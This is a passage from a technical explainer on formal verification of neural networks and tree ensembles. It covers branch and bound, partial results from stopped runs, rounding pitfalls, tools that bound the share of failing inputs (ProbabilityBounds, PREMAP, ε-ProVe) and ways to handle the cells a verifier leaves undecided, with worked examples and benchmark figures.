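An optimizer looks for the worst output, which for the house prices is the lowest one. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) points out that any input the optimizer tries gives an upper limit on the lowest price. The bounds on the branches give a lower limit.

If the optimizer stops after finding a house priced at 46,000 and proving that no price is below 43,000, the true minimum lies between the two. The property fails, and the worst violation is 4,000 to 7,000 below the 50,000 threshold. If the lowest price found had been 52,000, with the same lower limit, we would not yet know whether the property holds.

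An optimizer may discard branches that still contain violations, so an engineer can't assume that discarded branches are safe. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), the algorithm can drop any branch whose lower bound is above the best value found so far, because the minimum can't be there. Once the optimizer has found the house at 46,000, it can drop a branch with a lower bound of 47,000, even though that branch may contain houses priced at 48,000, which also violate the property.

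The problem doesn't arise if the program only has to decide whether the property holds. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this version, in which the best value starts at a margin of zero. Until the program finds a violation, it discards only branches with a positive margin, and these are safe.

#### Searching for the largest safe perturbation

The *robustness radius* of an input is the distance to its nearest failure. A program can narrow it down by repeatedly choosing a radius and using a solver to check whether any input within that distance violates the property. In the procedure that Elsaleh and colleagues use, an unsat result raises the lower limit to the radius tested, and a sat result reduces the upper limit to the distance of the violating input found. After a timeout, the program leaves both limits unchanged and tries a different radius.

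Suppose the radius is known to lie between 0 and 0.1:

| Radius tested | Answer | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | unsat | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| 0.075 | sat, with a violating input at distance 0.071 | 0.05 to 0.071 |
| 0.06 | timeout | 0.05 to 0.071 |

If the run stops here, we know that every input up to 0.05 away is safe and that there is a failure 0.071 away. We don't know whether there are any failures between those two distances.

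Early stops are common in this kind of search. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to find the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The ordinary version of their program finished for 160 images, and the version that reuses earlier work finished for 185. The search returns its current limits when time runs out, so both versions returned an interval wider than the target for more than 800 images.

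The lower limit from an incomplete verifier can be far below the true radius. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared the two on small digit classifiers, and in one comparison the best lower limit was less than half the true radius. At that ratio, a network that withstands changes of up to 0.1 would be proven robust only to changes of less than 0.05.

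*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used an attack, a guided search for a violating input, to set an upper limit on the unknown true radius. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the lower limit was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper one. The gap could come from either limit, so the midpoint isn't a good estimate of the radius.

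### Conditions for a valid partial result

All of these conclusions assume that the bounds are sound, that splitting loses no inputs, and that rounding errors are too small to change an answer.

#### Sound bounds

A wrong unsat answer doesn't affect the proofs for other cells, but it makes the upper limit on the violation rate too low. If one of the 62 cells reported safe in the example fails throughout, the true rate could be as high as 39 percent. Such mistakes are hard to notice because an unsat answer comes without a counterexample to check.

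One way to test a tool is to give it problems with known answers. The 2025 competition included a set called SoundnessBench, in which every problem has a violating input that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Any unsat answer on this set probably means that the tool has a bug. Another check is to run the model on random inputs from the boxes marked safe, since a single failure shows that the record is wrong. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, does a similar check internally by comparing outputs on sampled inputs with the bounds it has calculated. The organizers of that competition eventually want solvers to produce a proof with every unsat answer.

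#### Splits that lose no inputs

A program that splits boxes must make sure that the pieces cover the original box and don't overlap. If the pieces leave a gap, no solver call examines it, and the run can end with unsat even though the gap contains failures. If two safe pieces overlap, the program counts some of the safe volume twice, which makes the upper limit on the violation rate too low.

In November 2026, Davis and colleagues presented a machine-checked proof that VERAPAK's splitting procedure avoids both faults. The procedure cuts each of M chosen variables into d equal parts, which gives dᴹ pieces. With d = 4, for example, a box measuring 10 by 8 becomes 16 pieces measuring 2.5 by 2. Davis and colleagues modeled the procedure in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and proved three things:

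- The pieces together make up the original box, and their volumes add up to its volume.
- No two pieces overlap, except along their edges.
- The splitting eventually ends, even if the solver returns "unknown" every time.

The proof that splitting ends relies on the finite precision of computer numbers. In the format used in the proof, the smallest gap between two numbers is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so an interval of width 1 can be halved at most 149 times. With five inputs, that allows 745 successive halvings, and the number of boxes could double each time. The proof therefore rules out an endless loop but doesn't guarantee that the run will finish in a practical amount of time.

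The proof covers only the splitting procedure. It assumes that the solvers that VERAPAK calls return correct answers, and it treats coordinates as exact real numbers, but the Python program rounds them. To test whether the proved properties hold in the code, Davis and colleagues ran it on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations. The tests allowed small discrepancies, including a relative error of one part in 10,000, so they could have missed a very thin gap.

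Such a gap can arise because the published procedure computes the upper edge of each piece by adding the step size to the lower edge, but computes the lower edge of the next piece by multiplication. If it cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten parts using ordinary double-precision numbers, one piece ends at 0.5 + 0.1, which the computer stores as 0.6. The next begins at 6 × 0.1, which it stores as 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies between the two. Using the same stored number for both edges would avoid it.

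Anyone with the record of a stopped run can check that s, v and u add up to 1. Calculating the upper limit as 1 − s is also safer than using v + u. Suppose a bug drops three undecided cells from the 100-cell example, leaving 62 safe, 9 violating and 26 undecided. Then v + u gives 35 percent, while 1 − s still gives the correct limit of 38 percent. Using 1 − s doesn't help when cells overlap, because counting safe cells twice inflates s.

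#### Rounding and hardware

Most proofs concern an exact version of the network, but the deployed network rounds after each step, so its result can depend on the order of the steps. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because it can't store 100,000,001. *TAO* (2025) lists the order of summation and the way the software combines operations among the reasons the same network can give different outputs on different systems. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the exact version of a network is the wrong thing to verify for this reason.

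Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, replaying the same counterexample on different hardware sometimes produced different outputs. An input that violated the property during the verification run might satisfy it on the organizers' machine. The organizers hadn't seen this in earlier competitions, so they scored the results twice, once with an exact check and once with a tolerance of 0.000001.

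With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as incorrect rose from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, the entrant that bases its unsat answers on samples, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. The totals probably rose because the looser check accepts more counterexamples, and each accepted counterexample makes another tool's unsat answer count as wrong.

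Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance of this kind changes the property being checked. If a property requires an output above zero and the lowest possible output is 0.0000005, the property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.000001 that output counts as a violation. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample to violate the original property exactly, in one fixed software environment. If a counterexample misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points but can't use it to overturn another tool's unsat answer.

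A counterexample found before verification stops early still shows that the model breaks the property, but if the violation is tiny, it may not occur on another computer. With a price floor of 50,000, a predicted price of 41,000 is a violation on any machine, but a prediction of 49,999.9999 on one machine might reach 50,000 on another. The engineer should replay each counterexample on the system that will run the model.

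Nobody can replay every input in a safe box, so the engineer can instead prove a slightly stricter property. If rounding changes the predicted price by less than 1, a proof that the exact price is always above 50,001 guarantees that the deployed model's price stays above 50,000.

Another option is to verify the network's program code, including its rounding, but current tools for this often run out of time or memory. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time on 539 tasks and out of memory on the other 211. Another verifier, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones in the same configuration.

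## Bounding the share of failing inputs within a time limit

A yes-or-no verifier can stop at the first violating input it finds, but measuring the violation rate means accounting for all of them, which is a harder problem. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete. Their proof uses a known translation of logical formulas into networks, in which each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violating inputs could therefore also count the solutions of any such formula, and no known method does that quickly.

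Approximating the number of failing inputs is also hard. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a count within a constant factor of the true one. If the true count is zero, an estimate within a constant factor of it must also be zero, so such an algorithm would also decide whether any violation exists. Estimating the failure rate to within a percentage point is a weaker requirement, and most practical methods aim for something like it.

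### Exact counting

The exact algorithm in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each box contains any input that violates the property and any input that meets it. If no input violates the property, the whole box is safe, and if no input meets it, the whole box is violating. If the box contains both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. At the end, it adds up the volumes of the violating boxes.

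In a toy example with two inputs that each range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the algorithm finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible combinations violate the property, a rate of 87.7 percent. The algorithm can finish because the number of steps is finite. If the inputs were continuous, it would keep splitting boxes along any slanted boundary between good and bad combinations and never finish.

For networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it hit the 24-hour limit every time, and so did the counts for the ACAS Xu networks. The results show only a dash for these runs, although any boxes the program had already classified would have given valid bounds on the share of failing inputs.

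### ProbabilityBounds

Boetius and colleagues built an algorithm around those limits. ProbabilityBounds reports a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate after every round, so an engineer can stop it at any time and keep the latest pair. It starts with the whole domain as a single undecided box and with bounds of 0 and 1. Each round has five steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability. Deciding a box narrows the range by exactly that box's probability, so the most probable boxes promise the most progress.
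2. Bound the model's output on each selected box. The tests used CROWN, a method that encloses the output between two linear functions of the input.
3. Classify each box as safe or violating if the bounds allow it.
4. Add the probability of the new violating boxes to the lower bound, and subtract the probability of the new safe boxes from the upper bound.
5. Split the boxes that are still undecided, each along one variable. To choose the variable, the program tries every possible cut with cheap interval arithmetic and takes the most promising one.

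Here is a run that handles one box per round:

| Round | Box selected (probability) | Result | Bounds on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole domain (1.00) | Undecided, split into A (0.70) and B (0.30) | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | A (0.70) | Undecided, split into A1 (0.45) and A2 (0.25) | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | A1 (0.45) | Safe | 0 to 0.55 |
| 4 | B (0.30) | Undecided, split into B1 (0.20) and B2 (0.10) | 0 to 0.55 |
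| 5 | A2 (0.25) | Safe | 0 to 0.30 |
| 6 | B1 (0.20) | Violating | 0.20 to 0.30 |

If the run stops here, the program has never examined B2 separately, and the width of the final range equals B2's probability.

#### Why the bounds hold at every round

After every round, the two bounds are the limits v and 1 − s from the three-part record, measured by probability. If the output bounds are valid, every box counted in v lies entirely inside the set of violating inputs and every box counted in s lies entirely outside it, so the true rate lies between the two limits. This doesn't depend on how the program selects and splits boxes, so a poor choice wastes time but can't make the bounds wrong. However, Boetius and colleagues don't account for rounding errors in the computed probabilities.

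#### When the bounds converge

Valid bounds could still get stuck at, say, 0.1 and 0.6. Boetius and colleagues prove that both bounds approach the true rate if four conditions hold:

- The output bounds become exact as a box shrinks to a point. CROWN and interval arithmetic both meet this condition.
- The splitting rule never neglects a variable forever.
- The selection rule eventually reaches every undecided box that has a positive probability. Taking the most probable boxes first does this.
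- Inputs exactly on the boundary of the property have a total probability of zero.

A ReLU network can violate the last condition because its output can be constant over a whole region. If that constant equals the threshold, the output bounds may keep approaching it forever without showing whether the inputs in the region fail. Moving the threshold slightly solves the problem.

The splitting rule in the published tests doesn't meet the second condition, so the convergence proof doesn't cover those runs, though their bounds are still valid. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side of the box meets this condition and performed about as well. The proof also gives no rate of convergence, so an engineer can't use it to predict how long to wait.

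### The test on the ACAS Xu networks

Boetius and colleagues ran ProbabilityBounds on three of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" is never the highest when an intruder is distant and much slower than the network's own aircraft. A yes-or-no answer hardly distinguishes the networks, because 34 of the 45 violate this property.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for the exact rate |
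|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, a parallel version of exact counting. ProVe_SLR ran on more powerful hardware than ProbabilityBounds, which ran on a desktop computer without a graphics card.

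How long to wait depends on the decision. If the engineer only needs to know that the rate is below 3 percent, the run on N4,3 can stop after 10 seconds. For a limit of 2 percent, an hour isn't enough for N5,8, because the range still extends from just below the limit to well above it. If the true rate equals the limit exactly, the run might never be conclusive.

The bounds for N4,9 were weak. After a minute, the lower bound was still 0.00 percent, so the result hardly distinguished this network from one with no violations. After an hour, the upper bound was more than three times the lower one.

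### Volume or probability

The ACAS Xu percentages are shares of the input domain's volume, because the test treated every input as equally likely. They don't show how often the networks would err in real encounters between aircraft, because a small failing region might cover most of those encounters or none of them.

Volume also depends on how the engineer measures the inputs. Suppose living rooms range from 100 to 10,000 square feet and a model fails on all of those above 5,000. The failures take up about half of the range. If the model takes the logarithm of the area as its input instead, the same failures take up only 15 percent. The probability of failure is the same on either scale, because rescaling the input doesn't change how common those houses are.

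ProbabilityBounds accepts any input distribution for which a formula gives the probability of a box. This includes independent variables, mixtures of distributions, and Bayesian networks, which model how the variables depend on each other. For variables with a correlated normal distribution, the engineer can add a linear layer before the network to turn independent variables into correlated ones. The domain can be unbounded, because the probability of the outermost boxes shrinks as the splitting continues.

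The input distribution is usually an estimate, and the bounds don't account for error in it. If the true density is at most three times the assumed density everywhere, the true violation rate is at most three times the upper bound. For N4,3, this would raise the upper bound from 1.75 percent to 5.25 percent. Without such a limit on the error, the bounds apply only to the assumed distribution.

An engineer can guard against a wrong input distribution by saving the boxes and whether each is safe. A box's safety depends only on the model and the property, so the engineer can use the same list to compute new bounds when better data on the inputs arrives, without calling the verifier again. The published algorithm needs to keep only the two running totals, which are not enough to recompute the bounds.

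### Describing the safe set with polytopes

An undecided box contributes nothing to ProbabilityBounds until the program splits it into pieces that it can decide whole. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) can classify parts of such a box before splitting it. Its program bounds the network's margin from below by a linear function of the inputs. Wherever that function is positive, the true margin is also positive, so those inputs are safe. Similarly, wherever a linear upper bound on the margin is negative, the inputs violate the property.

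Suppose a box covers inputs x and y between 0 and 1, and the program proves that the margin lies between 2x − y − 0.5 and 2x − y + 0.5. The lower bound is positive on half of the box, and the upper bound is negative on a sixteenth of it, so between 6 and 50 percent of the box violates the property. ProbabilityBounds would have to treat the whole box as undecided.

The resulting pieces are polytopes, which have flat sides that can slant. Each run describes the safe set either from inside, as a union of polytopes that the program has proved safe, or from outside, as a union that contains every safe input. PREMAP repeatedly takes the region where the gap between the description and the true set seems largest, splits it on an input or a neuron, and computes new linear functions for both parts. The description is valid whenever the run stops.

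Zhang and colleagues measure progress by *coverage*, the volume of the description divided by the volume of the true set. From inside, coverage rises towards 100 percent, and from outside it falls towards 100 percent. These are some of their results from inside:

| Task | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space, two inputs | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance, average of nine networks | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
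| Flight controller Dubinsrejoin, widest input range tested | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digit classifier, every pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| Digit classifier, any change to an 8-by-7 patch in a corner | 21.4% | 677 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes for the parking task and 106 minutes for the collision-avoidance networks. PREMAP's outer bound reached 108 percent for the parking task in about a second. The patch run reached its iteration limit while still far below its 75 percent target.

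Zhang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to check whether a digit classifier withstands changes of up to 0.04 to every pixel. It returned "unknown" under a 300-second limit. PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that appeared to cover the entire region. This isn't quite a proof of the property, because PREMAP estimates volumes by sampling, and a sample can miss a thin gap between the polytopes.

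Each polytope comes with a proof that all of its inputs are safe, so an input filter can rely on it. The polytope's volume is estimated by sampling, however, so every coverage claim, such as "at least 90 percent of the domain is safe", is subject to sampling error.

#### The 2025 successor

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which chooses the neurons to split more carefully and draws new samples as the regions shrink. It also gives confidence intervals for the volumes. With 2,000 samples per region, most of the 90 percent intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

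When both programs split on neurons, the older one covered 49 percent of the safe set for a lunar-lander controller in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 reached its 75 percent target in 30 seconds. For Dubinsrejoin, the older program covered nothing in ten minutes and PREMAP2 covered 46.5 percent. But Zhang and colleagues had reached 75 percent on the same task in about three minutes by splitting on inputs. For a network with few inputs, choosing whether to split on inputs or neurons can matter more than which version of the program is used.

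The order reverses for images. Björklund and colleagues took photographs of traffic signs and allowed any change within a small patch, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels. With three color values per pixel, that leaves 27 to 108 free inputs. Leaving aside the cases that every program solved without splitting, these are the shares in which each reached 90 percent coverage from inside within ten minutes:

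| Program | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 79% | 68% |
| PREMAP | 32% | 30% |
| ProbSpec (ProbabilityBounds) | 4% | 5% |

High coverage of the safe set doesn't imply a tight bound on failures. Suppose 98 percent of a domain is safe and a run covers 90 percent of that. The run has proved 88.2 percent of the domain safe, so it can only bound the violation rate at 11.8 percent, although the true rate is 2 percent. An outer approximation of the safe set is even less informative here. The whole domain is only 1.02 times as large as the safe set, so it meets a target of 110 percent without excluding any inputs. An engineer who cares about failures is better off measuring how much of the domain remains uncovered, or running the program on the failing outputs instead.

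Björklund and colleagues also compared the programs on a fairness question, with a network that predicts high incomes from five variables. PREMAP2 took about half a minute for each sex and found that the network predicts a high income for 51.1 to 53.2 percent of women and for 66.9 to 68.5 percent of men. ProbSpec ran for ten minutes and got wider ranges, 46.4 to 55.4 percent for women and 63.3 to 70.8 percent for men, but its ranges don't depend on sampling.

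They conclude from the narrower ranges that the network breaks their fairness threshold, which they give as a difference of 0.15, or 15 percentage points. The printed averages don't quite support this, because the difference calculated from them could be anywhere from 13.7 to 17.4 points. The upper limit for women also varied by about 3 points between runs.

### Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

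ε-ProVe, the method in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, replaces the verifier with sampling. It splits boxes in the usual way, but to classify a box it runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from it. If all of them are safe, it marks the box as safe. If all of them violate the property, it marks the box as violating, and otherwise it splits the box.

If more than 0.5 percent of a box violates the property, the chance that 3,500 random inputs from it all satisfy the property is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance that this happens in even one of them stays below 0.1 percent. So with 99.9 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of each box marked safe violates the property.

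That means the "safe" boxes may contain failures, so they are a weaker basis for an input filter than boxes from a sound verifier. For N4,3, Boetius and colleagues report an upper bound from ε-ProVe of 3.61 percent at 99.9 percent confidence, after 65 seconds. If that run used the same settings and the figure counts every "safe" box as free of failures, the strict bound, which allows for failures in those boxes, is about 4.1 percent.

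ProbabilityBounds proved an upper bound of 2.92 percent for the same network after 10 seconds. It also did better on N5,8, with 4.13 percent after 10 seconds against 4.52 percent after 57 seconds for ε-ProVe. On N4,9, ε-ProVe's bound was much tighter, at 0.73 percent after 20 seconds against 1.55 percent after a minute for ProbabilityBounds. ProbabilityBounds gave a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 cases.

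*The #DNN-Verification Problem* presents another randomized method, CountingProVe. It cuts the domain at the median of some sampled violating inputs, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until it can quickly count the violations in the remaining part exactly. Then it scales the count up as if every cut had divided the violations evenly, and reduces the result slightly. On average, the result is a little below the true rate, but a single attempt can be far too high. CountingProVe therefore makes 350 attempts and uses the lowest result as its lower bound. The chance that all 350 are too high is below 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 percent. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper bound.

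Stopping CountingProVe early lowers the confidence in its result. If it stops after 175 attempts, the chance of error is guaranteed to be at most 8.8 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the full planned run. A report of an interrupted run therefore has to give the confidence for the number of attempts completed, not the number planned.

On another ACAS Xu network, N2,1, CountingProVe took about four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45 and 5.01 percent. ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to mark 97.47 percent of the domain as safe. Plain sampling, with a million random inputs, took 0.6 seconds and gave a violation rate of 0.75 percent, with a statistical error of about 0.02 percentage points. It is the obvious choice for an engineer who wants only the rate and accepts a confidence level. ε-ProVe is worth the extra time if the engineer also needs to know where the apparently safe regions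 are, and a sound method is worth it if the engineer needs proof that they are safe.

### Tree ensembles and language models

The proof for ProbabilityBounds doesn't require a neural network. For a tree ensemble, valid output bounds on a box are easy to compute. The program finds the lowest and highest leaf values that inputs in the box can reach in each tree, then sums the lowest values and the highest values separately. If one tree can contribute 20,000 or 35,000 and another always contributes 40,000, the price lies between 60,000 and 75,000, so the box meets the floor of 50,000.

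Trees have an advantage here because the range for the violation rate can close completely after a finite number of cuts. If the program cuts boxes only at the trees' own thresholds, it eventually reaches boxes on which each tree has a single reachable leaf, and the output bounds are then exact. A large ensemble can require so many cuts that the engineer will usually have to stop with a range. The 2026 counting tool of Naik and colleagues gives a statistical estimate instead.

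Language models are a much worse fit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. A program would have to bound the model's output over large sets of unrelated texts at once, and such bounds would probably be too loose to decide anything.

The same method does work for a single prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every complete reply. Suppose a program automatically checks replies, starting with the most probable, and finds acceptable replies with a total probability of 60 percent and unacceptable ones with a total of 5 percent. The model then gives an unacceptable reply to this prompt with a probability between 5 and 40 percent, and the range narrows as the program checks more replies. The range applies only to this prompt.

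### Where the bounds stay too wide

The range narrows more slowly with each additional input variable. The undecided boxes line the boundary between passing and failing inputs. As a rough geometric estimate, with n variables and boxes of side h, covering the boundary takes about 1/hⁿ⁻¹ boxes, and their total volume is proportional to h. Halving the undecided share therefore takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes, which is twice as many for two variables, 16 times for five and 64 times for seven.

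The run on N4,3 fits this estimate well. Between 10 seconds and one hour, a 360-fold increase in time, the range became 4.4 times narrower. The estimate predicts that this much narrowing takes about 360 times as many boxes when there are five inputs. The ranges for the other two networks narrowed faster, which can happen when the boundary hardly depends on some of the inputs. An engineer can use the estimate to judge whether another hour is likely to help, but not to set a deadline.

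Boetius and colleagues tested the limits of their approach on a benchmark based on US census data. The program had to check whether a network that predicts incomes treats men and women alike. It finished in under 30 minutes with up to seven input variables, but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values. Network size made little difference, even at 10,000 neurons, though the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and may not have had more complicated boundaries.

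Even a larger network can be manageable when few of its inputs vary. When Boetius and colleagues let only two of the five ACAS Xu inputs vary, and only slightly, problems took 21 seconds on average. So it may help to fix the inputs whose values are known in deployment before starting a run.

Rare failures are hard to bound even when the model has few input variables, because the upper bound can't fall below the undecided share. If 0.2 percent of the domain is undecided and the program has found no violating box, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 500. For a system that handles a million inputs a day, that range runs from no failures to 2,000 a day.

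The lower bound stays at zero until an entire box fits inside the failing region. If the failures form a small cube that takes up a billionth of a domain with five inputs, a box must be halved about 30 times before it is small enough to fit inside. ProbabilityBounds selects the most probable boxes first, so it works through all the larger undecided boxes before reaching one that small. An ordinary search for counterexamples is a better use of the time in this case, because it can move toward inputs with worse outputs however small the failing region is.

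## What to do with the part left undecided

The stopped run in the 100-cell example leaves 29 cells undecided. The engineer can give the solver more time, pass the cells to another method, or test them by running the model on samples. Giving the solver more time requires no new tools, and any answer it produces is a proof, but it may not decide any more cells. Another method can decide cells that the first could not, but the engineer has to set it up and check that its answers are trustworthy. Testing takes a predictable amount of time and works on any model that runs, but it can't prove a cell safe.

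### More time for the same solver

On hard problems, extra time often settles very little. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens with branch and bound. The number of branches a verifier can process grows in proportion to the time limit, but the number it may need grows exponentially with the number of neurons it has to split on. If each further neuron doubles the number of branches, a limit 200 times as long lets the verifier split on only seven or eight more neurons.

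They ran α,β-CROWN with three time limits on image classifiers, checking 100 images for each network. These are the shares of images that it could neither verify nor refute:

| Network | 10 s per image | 30 s | 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 neurons | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| Color photographs, convolutional network | 28% | 22% | 20% |

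Liao and colleagues chose these networks, which were not trained with verification in mind, because they are hard to verify. On a much larger network trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN left no image undecided and took 2 seconds on average.

An engineer can look for the same pattern in the log of a stopped run. If each cell had a limit of 60 seconds and nearly all the settled cells took less than 5, raising the limit to 600 seconds will probably settle few of the rest. If many cells finished between 30 and 60 seconds, a longer limit is more promising. For a run that extracts violation ranges, coarser settings may be a better use of the extra time than a longer limit.

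#### Predicting a timeout during the run

A program can also make this judgment while the solver is running. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) present one that predicts every 10 seconds whether a verifier will finish within its 600-second limit.

At each check, the program records how many branches the verifier has created and closed, how deep the splitting has gone, and the current bounds on the output. It also uses facts from the start of the run, such as how close an attack came to finding a violation. A random forest trained on other runs then estimates how likely the run is to time out. If that probability exceeds 99 percent, the program stops the run and records "unknown". If the run would in fact have finished, its answer is lost, but the program doesn't report a false one.

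Kaulen, König and Hoos tested the method with three verifiers and 11 sets of problems by replaying recorded runs. On average, it reduced the running time by 64 percent. It identified 84 percent of the timeouts and wrongly abandoned 5 percent of the instances that the verifier would have solved. Both rates count only instances that were still running after the first 10 seconds, so the share of all solvable instances wrongly abandoned was much smaller.

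The confidence threshold controls the balance between time saved and answers lost. Adding up the results for α,β-CROWN over all 11 sets, where full-length runs solved 5,785 instances, gives these totals:

| Confidence required to stop a run | GPU time | Solvable instances lost |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | About 325 hours | 0 |
| 99% | 71 hours | 17 |
| 90% | 49 hours | 41 |
| 50% | 35 hours | 160 |

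The prediction was much less reliable where the training data contained few slow successes. On one set of image problems, the program abandoned 53 percent of the solvable instances that the verifier VeriNet was still working on after 10 seconds. VeriNet solved 176 instances in that set, most within the first 10 seconds, so the program lost only 8 solutions.

The random forests learn from several hundred runs of the same verifier on similar problems, and the reported savings don't include the time for those runs. The method therefore doesn't help with a single long run. An engineer who has divided a domain into thousands of boxes could let the first few hundred runs go to their full limit and train the forests on those.

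Kaulen, König and Hoos also tried to predict the running time itself from the first 10 seconds, but concluded that these predictions didn't generalize well enough to be useful. So the method can help users decide which calls to abandon, but not estimate how long the others will need.

#### Searching the likeliest violations first

The order in which a verifier explores its open branches also affects what it achieves in the extra time. A simple branch-and-bound program explores them in the order it created them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier that starts with the branches most likely to contain a violation.

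Oliva gives each open branch a score:

score = ½ · (depth of the branch / number of neurons) + ½ · (bound of the branch / lowest bound)

The first term favors deep branches, because more of their neurons are settled and a negative bound there is less likely to be caused by approximation. The second term favors branches whose bounds are further below zero. In the earlier example with bounds of −3,000 and −7,000 at the same depth, Oliva would take the branch at −7,000 first.

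One version of Oliva always picks the highest-scoring branch, while another sometimes picks a lower-scoring one, especially early in the run, in case the score is misleading. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues tested both on 690 robustness problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The first version solved 539. A baseline with the same bounding method and the same rule for choosing neurons, but no scoring, solved 276, and α,β-CROWN solved 307.

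Oliva's largest speed-up over the baseline was about 80-fold, but the median was only 2.2-fold, and in the worst case it took roughly 50 times as long. The gains came mainly from problems where the property was violated. Where the property held, Oliva was about as fast as the baseline, because a proof has to close every branch regardless of the order in which they are explored.

This makes search order useful to an engineer who suspects that an undecided cell contains a failure. Finding a failure hardly changes the three-part record, though, because the rest of the cell stays undecided.

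#### Reusing what the stopped run learned

A verifier given more time can sometimes reuse earlier results instead of starting again. Elsaleh and colleagues use the term *conflicts* for the combinations of active and inactive neurons that a verifier has ruled out, and they prove when these can be reused in a later query.

Suppose the solver is searching a box of houses with living rooms of 1,000 to 3,000 square feet for a violation, meaning a house that the model prices at 50,000 or less. It proves that no violation occurs with neuron A active and neuron B inactive, and then the call times out. The engineer cuts the box at 2,000 square feet and searches each half. Every house in either half was also in the original box, so that combination still can't produce a violation, and the solver can skip it in both halves.

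In general, write X for the set of inputs that a query covers and Y for the set of outputs that count as violations. Conflicts from query 1 remain valid for query 2 if both concern the same network and

X₂ ⊆ X₁ and Y₂ ⊆ Y₁

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Any violation of the second query would then be a violation of the first as well, so whatever the first query has ruled out stays ruled out. Lowering the price floor from 50,000 to 40,000 meets the condition. Raising it to 60,000 doesn't, because a price of 55,000 is a violation only under the new floor. Widening the box or retraining the network also invalidates the saved conflicts.

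During the new search, a second solver, which handles true-or-false formulas, compares each branch with the inherited conflicts. It may rule out the branch at once, or deduce that a neuron has to be active or inactive. In the example, if A is already active, B must be active too.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on queries that arose while training a safety certificate for spacecraft docking. The program started each query with a 5-second limit. After a timeout, it halved the box along its longest side, passed the conflicts on to both halves and multiplied the limit by 1.5. Reuse cut the average time per query from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. With reuse, the program solved all 491 queries within 20 minutes each, compared with 489 without it. These figures exclude 189 queries that finished without splitting, where there was nothing to reuse.

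Reusing conflicts from earlier queries gave a speed-up of only 1.35 times in the search for the robustness radius of digit images. The search tries both larger and smaller radii, but a query can inherit conflicts only from queries with a larger radius. To reuse conflicts after an interruption, an engineer also needs a tool that writes them to disk before the process ends.

### Passing the rest to another method

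Verifiers have different strengths, so cells that one can't decide may be easy for another. The second verifier shouldn't have to repeat the first one's proofs. Researchers who verify ordinary software worked out how to avoid this repetition before the same problem arose for neural networks.

#### Conditional model checking

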